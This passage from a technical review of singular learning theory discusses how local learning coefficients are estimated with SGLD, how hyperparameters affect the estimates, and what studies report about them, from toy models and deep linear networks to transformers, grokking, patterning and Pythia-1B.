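| Curvature h | nβ = 4,621, γ = 1 | nβ = 4,621, γ = 100 | nβ = 100, γ = 1 | nβ = 100, γ = 100 |
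|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.495 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.489 | 0.158 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.158 | 0.002 | 0.005 | <0.001 |

The correct value is ½ in every cell. When a valley's curvature h varies by direction, the estimate is roughly half the number of directions in which h exceeds γ/(nβ). A large γ therefore leaves shallow directions out of the estimate, while a small γ lets the chain move into regions with a different loss and LLC.

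These contributions also assume that the chain has run long enough. It starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the spread in a given direction takes about 1/(η(nβh + γ)) steps to approach its final value. The MNIST runs used η = 10⁻⁵, γ = 100 and 400 steps, but a direction with very little curvature needs about 1,000 steps. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates tended to rise as they lengthened the chain from 100 to 1,000 steps, so the estimate of around 1,000 is probably too low even for those settings. They recommend running the chain until the loss is flat and discarding everything before that point as burn-in, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

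They regard the step size as the most important setting. To check it, they borrow a formula from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical error. They calculate the acceptance probability on about one step in twenty, without rejecting anything, and aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower value means that the steps are too large, and a higher one means that larger steps would save computation. (The published advice gives these two adjustments the wrong way round.)

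Much too large a step size makes the chain diverge. If the loss is w⁴, the gradient part of one update changes w by −2ηnβw³. Once w exceeds 1/√(ηnβ), this change carries it past the minimum to a point farther away than where it started, and the next step overshoots by more. With η = 10⁻⁵ and nβ = 4,621, the threshold is 4.65.

An estimate can also be negative, although a true LLC cannot. This happens when the chain finds a lower loss than at w*, often because training stopped before reaching a minimum. Smaller steps, a shorter chain or a larger γ can prevent it, but they reduce how much of the valley the chain explores. In one experiment, Furman and Lau instead replaced the training labels with the network's own outputs, so that the current weights fitted the data perfectly. This rules out negative values, but the estimate then describes the function the network currently computes, not the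 original task.

SGLD settings that suit one network may not suit another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), SGLD with calibrated settings gave an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network. Settings carried over from a variant of the network with a different activation function gave 157 ± 57.

### Treating nβ as a setting

Later studies often choose β for convenience instead of fixing it at 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) explains that SGLD behaves better at other values. Lau and colleagues had already used β = 1/log 100 for a language model with 3.4 million weights, which they trained in minibatches of 100. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists n, β and γ as hyperparameters, or settings the experimenter chooses.

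Watanabe's theorem allows β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. For a single data set, every positive β can be written this way, so the theorem rules out no choice of β, but it also gives no bound on the error at that n. If nβ stays fixed as n grows, β falls like 1/n, which is faster than the theorem allows. The sampled distribution then stops narrowing, and the estimate describes the loss surface at a height of about λ/(nβ) above the minimum, instead of in the limit as that height goes to zero. For an LLC of 92, the height is 0.02 at nβ = 4,621 and 0.92 at nβ = 100.

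Chen and Murfet prove, under assumptions about the network's gradients, that LLC estimates for sequence models are insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain strength. The estimates therefore describe a simplified version of the data distribution, and β acts as a "resolution dial" that controls how much detail this version keeps. Chen and Murfet argue that this control can be useful, but it also means that two estimates are comparable only if they use the same nβ and γ. The insensitivity to weak patterns might explain why estimates are often stable when w* is not an exact minimum.

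The Gaussian pull is another departure from the theorem, which assumes a bounded region. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the coefficient defined with the Gaussian equals the true LLC, but they do not prove it. A proof would need a further restriction on the region. With γ fixed, the Gaussian's penalty on a distant minimum stays constant as n grows, but if that minimum has a lower loss than w*, its advantage keeps increasing. Given enough data and time, the sampler would leave w* for it.

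### Tests on networks with a known answer

A deep linear network extends reduced-rank regression from two weight matrices to any number, and its loss surface is degenerate for the same reason. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for λ at any depth, which let Furman and Lau check the estimates.

Furman and Lau generated random networks of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, with 54 to 100 networks of each size. The largest had up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000. For each network they created 100,000 or a million examples from its own outputs, ran SGLD for 10,000 or 50,000 steps with γ = 1, and kept only the last tenth of the samples. The step size had to fall from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at every size, and also when the chain started from weights that SGD had found. The relative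 errors are plotted, but Furman and Lau don't give a single number that summarises them. Some chains diverged, and others had low acceptance rates, which suggest that their estimates are less reliable.

This is the best evidence that the method can work at scale, but it has limits. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all perfect solutions, so it is only a lower bound on the LLC of the randomly chosen solution in each test. Furman and Lau also developed their tuning advice on these networks. In a deep linear network, the LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions, so the test doesn't cover anything like the eighth-power valley in the opening example.

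Lau, Murfet and Wei tested steeper powers in models with two weights and 1,000 examples. For the loss a²b⁶, where λ = 0.17, SGLD gave 0.11 on average, and for a²b⁴, where λ = 0.25, it gave 0.14. For the cross-shaped valley a²b², where λ = 0.50, it gave 0.29 or 0.32 depending on the step size. A more careful sampler gave 0.12, 0.19 and 0.33 for the same three losses, so SGLD is not the main cause of the shortfall. Part of the shortfall comes from the limited number of examples. For the cross with γ = 1, the average over the sampled distribution is about 0.37 even without noise in the data, because the multiplicity term is still large at n = 1,000. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm for finding the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables, which could supply many more such test cases.

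For networks with non-linearities, Furman and Lau could only compare samplers with each other. On a small ReLU network, SGLD agreed with MALA for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples and was much faster on the larger ones. Both samplers used the same β and started from the same weights, so their agreement shows that using minibatches barely changes the estimate, but not that either sampler finds the true LLC.

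Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a stricter benchmark from deep linear networks. They generated solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate, including solutions with different LLCs in the same model. They compared SGLD with four relatives, on 100 problems for each size of network:

- RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step size of each weight to its recent gradients.
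- SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum.

At the most degenerate solutions, in networks of up to 100 million weights, every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers tolerated a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because it fails obviously when the steps are too large, whereas SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate. They saw the same contrast when measuring single attention heads in a small four-layer language model.

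The ranking was different in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, the only size at which Hitchcock and Hoogland could also test less degenerate solutions. The momentum samplers did best overall in these networks. SGLD's estimates were accurate at the less degenerate solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones. Both adaptive samplers overestimated the LLC at the less degenerate solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. An error that depends on degeneracy is a problem for anyone tracking a network through training, because its degeneracy may change along the way.

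Theory offers little help in choosing between samplers. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD require that the gradient grow no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast to meet this requirement whenever N is above 1. They regard it as an open problem why local sampling succeeds, and in particular what determines the region that a chain explores in practice.

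### Training choices and the LLC of an image classifier

Lau and colleagues then applied the estimator to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, with five random seeds for each setting, and estimated the LLC at regular intervals during training. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy.

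These estimates are usable only for comparing the runs with each other, because nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet. Lau and colleagues calibrated SGLD once for each group of runs and kept the settings fixed so that the estimates would be comparable. They removed the few chains that diverged or gave negative values. At these settings, γ has almost no effect. With η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, the noise moves a weight by about 0.024 in a flat direction, while γ = 1 would allow a typical distance of 1. The step size and chain length therefore set the size of the neighbourhood, and a longer chain could give a different estimate.

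The link between the LLC and accuracy is a correlation, and the theory predicts only a small direct effect. For Bayesian prediction with weights sampled near w*, the expected test loss is L(w*) + λ(w*)/n, where λ(w*) is the LLC. With n = 50,000 training examples, lowering the LLC by 500 reduces this loss by 0.01. A better training method may also reduce L(w*), so the gain in accuracy may not come from the lower LLC.

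### Is a network with a low LLC simple?

A preference for low λ might explain why neural networks often learn simple rules even when they could memorise the data. Lau and colleagues credit Joar Skalse with the objection, made in 2023, that this explanation is circular. A low LLC means that many nearby weight settings give almost the same predictions, so a preference for low LLC is a preference for functions that the network can implement in many ways. One still has to show that these functions are simple in some independent sense, such as having a short description.

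They accept the point and illustrate it with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a random lookup table. If f₂ is the truth, the best weight is 0. The error near it is proportional to w⁸ and the squared error to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is the truth, the best weight is 1. The error near it is proportional to 1 − w, so λ = 1/2. If f₁ and f₂ differ by 1 in mean squared error, 56 per cent of the weights are within 0.0001 of the lookup table and only 0.13 per cent are that close to the identity, so this model is strongly biased towards the more complicated function.

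Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weight only blends two ready-made functions. They suggest that the weights of a real network are more like the source code of a program, and that for such models the LLC might match complexity in a sense that does not depend on the architecture. They offer this as a research direction, without evidence. The preference for low LLC has also been proved only for Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that it holds for SGD too, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning and "not directly" applicable to SGD.

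## Following training and testing the estimates in language models, 2023 to 2026

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals, estimate the LLC of each one, and look for times when the estimate rises, falls or levels off. They expect those times to matter because of the trade-off in Watanabe's free-energy law, under which the most probable region of the posterior is the one with the lowest nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Suppose that region B has a lower loss than region A but a higher LLC. With few examples, the log n term can outweigh the difference in loss, making A more probable. The loss term grows faster with n, so the posterior moves from A to B, a different kind of solution, around the sample size at which n(L_A − L_B) begins to exceed (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

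### From sample size to training time

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied this switch in a network with 18 weights. The network is trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is non-zero in each example. Each input has three weights, two that place it as a point in the plane and one that is a bias. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is zero when these points form certain regular polygons. The hexagon has a corner for every input, but the pentagon leaves out one input, which the network cannot reconstruct.

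The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a mean squared error of 0.0687, while the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and an error of 0.0482. The hexagon's LLC is higher by 3/2 because the data determine three more weights. With a Gaussian likelihood the loss is half the squared error, so the losses differ by 0.0103. The two free energies are therefore equal when 0.0103n = 1.5 log n, at n ≈ 1,010. With 100 examples the pentagon's free energy is lower by 5.9, and with 10,000 the hexagon's is lower by 89. This calculation omits smaller terms in the free energy, which would shift the crossing point. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different values of n and found the main switch that the theory predicts.

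This calculation does not include training time. In an ordinary training run, the data set stays the same size and only the number of gradient steps grows. Yet Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern under SGD. The loss plateaued and then dropped, and the estimated LLC jumped with each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that a Bayesian transition underlies each of these training-time transitions. In support, they show that the same polygons appear in both processes and that SGD also moves from high loss and low LLC to low loss and high LLC.

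That order has another possible explanation that doesn't involve a posterior. In a deep linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, largest first. Each new component lowers the loss and makes the solution more complex. *Math for AI safety* lists the relation between the two staircases as an open problem even for these networks, partly because each plateau lies near a saddle point. The loss decreases in some directions from a saddle, so the volume of weights with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to zero with ε, and the LLC is undefined there. The estimator still returns a number at a saddle, but nobody has proved what it measures.

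### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on synthetic regression problems, in which the network is given several pairs of x and y from a hidden linear rule and must predict y for a new x. They smoothed each curve of LLC estimates and marked a stage boundary wherever its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time was close to zero.

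This divided the language model's training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow which. In the second, it began to use information about position and learned longer common phrases. In the third and fourth, it developed the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that together continue a repeated phrase. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, the circuit predicts "cat". The model developed heads that attend to the previous token in the third stage, and heads that use their output in the fourth. The regression transformer first learned the best guess it could make without using the examples in its input, then learned to infer the rule from them, and later specialised to the kinds of input it saw in training.

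Similar boundaries appeared in runs with other random seeds. In the regression transformer, statistics of the loss's second derivatives showed no clear boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for changes in behaviour that coincided with them, so some matches could be due to chance. The induction circuit is the most convincing match, because other researchers had already described it in models of this kind.

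The LLC also fell during some stages. If the loss fell too, the two leading terms of the free energy cannot explain the switch. A region with both a lower loss and a lower LLC is preferable at every sample size n, so there is no critical n at which it takes over. Hoogland and colleagues allow that smaller terms may matter, and they describe the link between Bayesian learning and training as an analogy.

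### Grokking and the question of timing

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new examples badly for a long time, then improves abruptly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied it in two-layer networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p and whose hidden units square their inputs. For a typical solution with K hidden units, they derive

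λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

provided that the network is not wide enough to represent every quadratic function. Each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. The formula subtracts one because multiplying the input weights by a and dividing the output weights by a² leaves the network's function unchanged. With p = 53 and K = 100, λ is 7,900, only slightly below half the number of weights, 7,950. Cullen and colleagues argue that for a solution with fewer distinct units, one should put that smaller number in place of K. With 20 distinct units, λ would be 1,580.

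Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising region with a higher LLC to a generalising region with a lower one, with training loss close to zero in both. The posterior therefore gives more weight to the generalising region from the start, so the free energy explains which solution is better but not why SGD takes so long to reach it. They treat the timing as a question about training dynamics and study it experimentally. They found that LLC estimates computed from the training data alone track the onset of generalisation.

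In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict the grokking delay from the free energy. The hypothesis, based on the Arrhenius law of chemistry, is that the time to grok is an exponential function of the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay fell as the measured change rose. Lakkapragada counts this as support, but the fit explained little of the variation, and the formula as printed gives a rise instead of a fall when the temperature is positive. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions. The Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states themselves, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring such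 barriers to future work. The barrier also determined how long a network stayed in the poor valley in the perceptron of 1992.

Two theoretical results make a link between SGD and the posterior plausible. Cullen and colleagues cite work in which SGD with a constant step size approximately samples a tempered posterior, and *Math for AI safety* cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Neither result implies that SGD ends up in distant regions in proportion to their posterior probability. A more direct test is to use the posterior to predict how a change in the data will affect training, and then train networks on the changed data.

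### Susceptibilities and patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran such tests, using a quantity called a susceptibility. Let L be the expected loss on the usual data, and replace a small fraction h of the data with a probe whose expected loss is L′. The total becomes L + h(L′ − L). The rule for how an average responds to β works for h as well, so for any function φ(w)

dE[φ]/dh = −nβ Cov(φ, L′ − L).

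Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility, χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L). Samples from the original tempered posterior are enough to estimate the response to any probe, without retraining.

In a language model, the probe can be a single token in its context, and φ can be the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. The results form a matrix with a row for each head and a column for each token. Garrett Baker and colleagues had computed this matrix for the 16 heads of Hoogland and colleagues' language model. Its second principal component linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction circuit in the weights. Wang and Murfet also cite a comparison in which half of the clusters found using susceptibilities in a small Pythia language model matched features that a sparse autoencoder, a common interpretability tool, had found in a larger one.

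Patterning runs the calculation backwards, from a desired change in the averages, dμ, to the smallest change in the data that should produce it, dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix. For the induction circuit, this means changing the weight in the loss of the tokens that the second component picks out. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of zero, one, two and four times the normal weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at zero weight, and formed earlier and more strongly at two and four times the normal weight. Models trained at the normal weight usually had one induction head, while those trained at four times that weight often had three. These results confirm that the component picks out the relevant tokens, but they provide little evidence about Bayesian learning, because under any theory a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases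 if doing so doesn't reduce its loss.

In a second, more informative experiment, a transformer learns to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data omit every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is incorrectly nested, so two rules fit the data perfectly. Nested checks the order of the parentheses, while Equal-Count only compares the totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, since only Nested rejects them.

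Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for training strings that affected the two solutions differently. They then built two new data sets with more of these strings and trained 100 models on each. Both rules still give the same answers on the new data sets.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings expected to raise the LLC of Nested | 0.004 |
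| More strings expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction, and the first eliminated Nested. But the strings meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a linear rule to hold. Another possible reason is that φ contains the original loss, whereas they measured the LLC with the loss on the new data. If the loss is quadratic in a single weight, adding data that make the loss steeper lowers the average of the original loss, so the susceptibility is negative, but the LLC stays at ½. Wang and Murfet regard the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis that these results support.

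### A billion-parameter model with a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared LLC estimates with an independently identified mechanism in a large pretrained model, which none of the studies above did. They used Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 public checkpoints. It has 144 components, with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position separately) in each of its 16 layers. The task is to close nested brackets of four types. The final model predicts the correct closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal too. Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components by removing or altering component outputs, without using LLC estimates.

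They estimate an LLC for each component by varying only its weights. The loss K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the altered model's predictions from those of the checkpoint, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum. They write τ for nβ and r² for 1/γ, and measure each weight in units of the typical weight size in its matrix.

For a quadratic loss, one can put these symbols into the earlier formula for a valley with a Gaussian pull. Adding up the contributions of all directions, with μ for the curvature of each, gives

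estimate = ½ Σ τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ).

The estimate is again roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, which here is 1/(τr²). With r = 1 and two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.001, the estimate depends on τ as follows.

| τ | Contribution of μ = 1 | Contribution of μ = 0.001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
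| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.995 |

The estimate changes slowly between τ = 10 and τ = 100 because no curvature lies in the range that this increase adds. Such a gap would let an experimenter choose τ with little effect on the estimate. Ji and colleagues computed the curvature spectrum for every component at every checkpoint and found no gap. At the final checkpoint, the count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr² up to 10⁶, and by a factor of 8.4 in the step to 10⁸. At these settings the estimate has no stable value, even though a single attention head has only about 2 million weights.

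They also checked how far SGLD moves the weights. With γ = 100, nβ = n/log n = 636 and 160 steps, the chains moved the weights by about three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Most of the estimates were negative because the gradient steps had in effect trained the model further on the small data set. In a separate sweep with a much weaker gradient term, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 of a uniform guess over its vocabulary. Keeping a chain in that region would take γ ≈ 700,000, but the loss would then have almost no influence and the chain would sample only the Gaussian. These tests cover one model and short chains, so they don't show that the chains in the small transformers strayed as far. But Hoogland and colleagues' stages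 depend on the same sampler, so the same check would be worth making there.

Ji and colleagues therefore used other methods for their main comparisons. At the final checkpoint, they sampled with a Metropolis chain and compared each component's estimate with its ablation effect, the change in predictions after setting its output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit and had only 177 positions to score. Changing the units, by perturbing all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their typical size, raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56.

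At the temperature of the Metropolis chain, the estimate ranks components almost exactly as the trace of the Fisher information matrix does (correlation 0.997). The trace is the sum of the curvatures μ, and for small τr² the formula reduces to ½τr² times the trace. The 0.64 is therefore as much evidence for a standard measure of curvature as for the LLC. Non-quadratic terms hardly matter in the region where predictions stay the same. At τr² = 10⁴, they changed the estimate by a median of 0.03 per cent. Singular learning theory has an advantage over curvature because it handles directions where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, but these measurements showed almost no sign of that advantage.

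Ji and colleagues compared changes in the Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next with changes in the ablation effect, after adjusting for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51. Most of this comes from a trend shared by the whole model, since replacing a component's ablation effect with the median over all components gives 0.50. The formula's count at τr² = 10⁶ is more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 for its own ablation effect and 0.13 for the median. For the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with their own effects is only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which increases the trace but adds no directions to the count. A monitor based on the count could therefore miss the growth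 of a circuit that has already formed.

### One temperature or many

The estimate depends so much on τ that one might report it over a range of temperatures instead of choosing one, and the free energy gives another reason to do so. Its leading terms at inverse temperature β are nβL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log(nβ), so lowering β has much the same effect as removing data. In the toy model of superposition with 10,000 examples, the posterior should switch from the hexagon back to the pentagon when β falls below about 0.1. In general, a structure inside a network should survive heating as long as nβ times the loss it saves exceeds the amount it adds to the complexity term, λ(w*) log(nβ). Gradually heating a trained network would then remove its structures in order, starting with those that save the least loss for their complexity, and the estimate would stay roughly flat between removals.

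Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the limit that defines the LLC, but it can change an estimate at finite nβ, so the choice of temperature matters. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² is roughly quartic away from its minimum and quadratic close to it, and estimating at a single temperature would reveal only one of these shapes. The estimate is close to ¼ when nβ is 100, because most samples lie where the quartic term dominates. It approaches ½ when nβ is in the hundreds of thousands, because the samples then lie near the minimum, where the quadratic term dominates.

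In Pythia-1B, the curve of the estimate against temperature has no flat stretches. By the quadratic formula, its slope depends mostly on the number of directions with curvature near 1/(τr²), so a temperature sweep produces a blurred histogram of the curvatures. Ji and colleagues also sampled seven components directly at five temperatures, from τ = 100 to τ = 1,000,000. Of 630 comparisons between the actual loss and its quadratic approximation, 405 passed their test for energy convergence. The failures were concentrated at low temperatures (τ = 100,000 and above), and in MLPs at the largest radius, so the curve at low temperatures depends on the quadratic formula. All of these samples stayed close to one checkpoint and varied one component at a time, so they cannot show whether heating the whole network would remove its circuits one by one.
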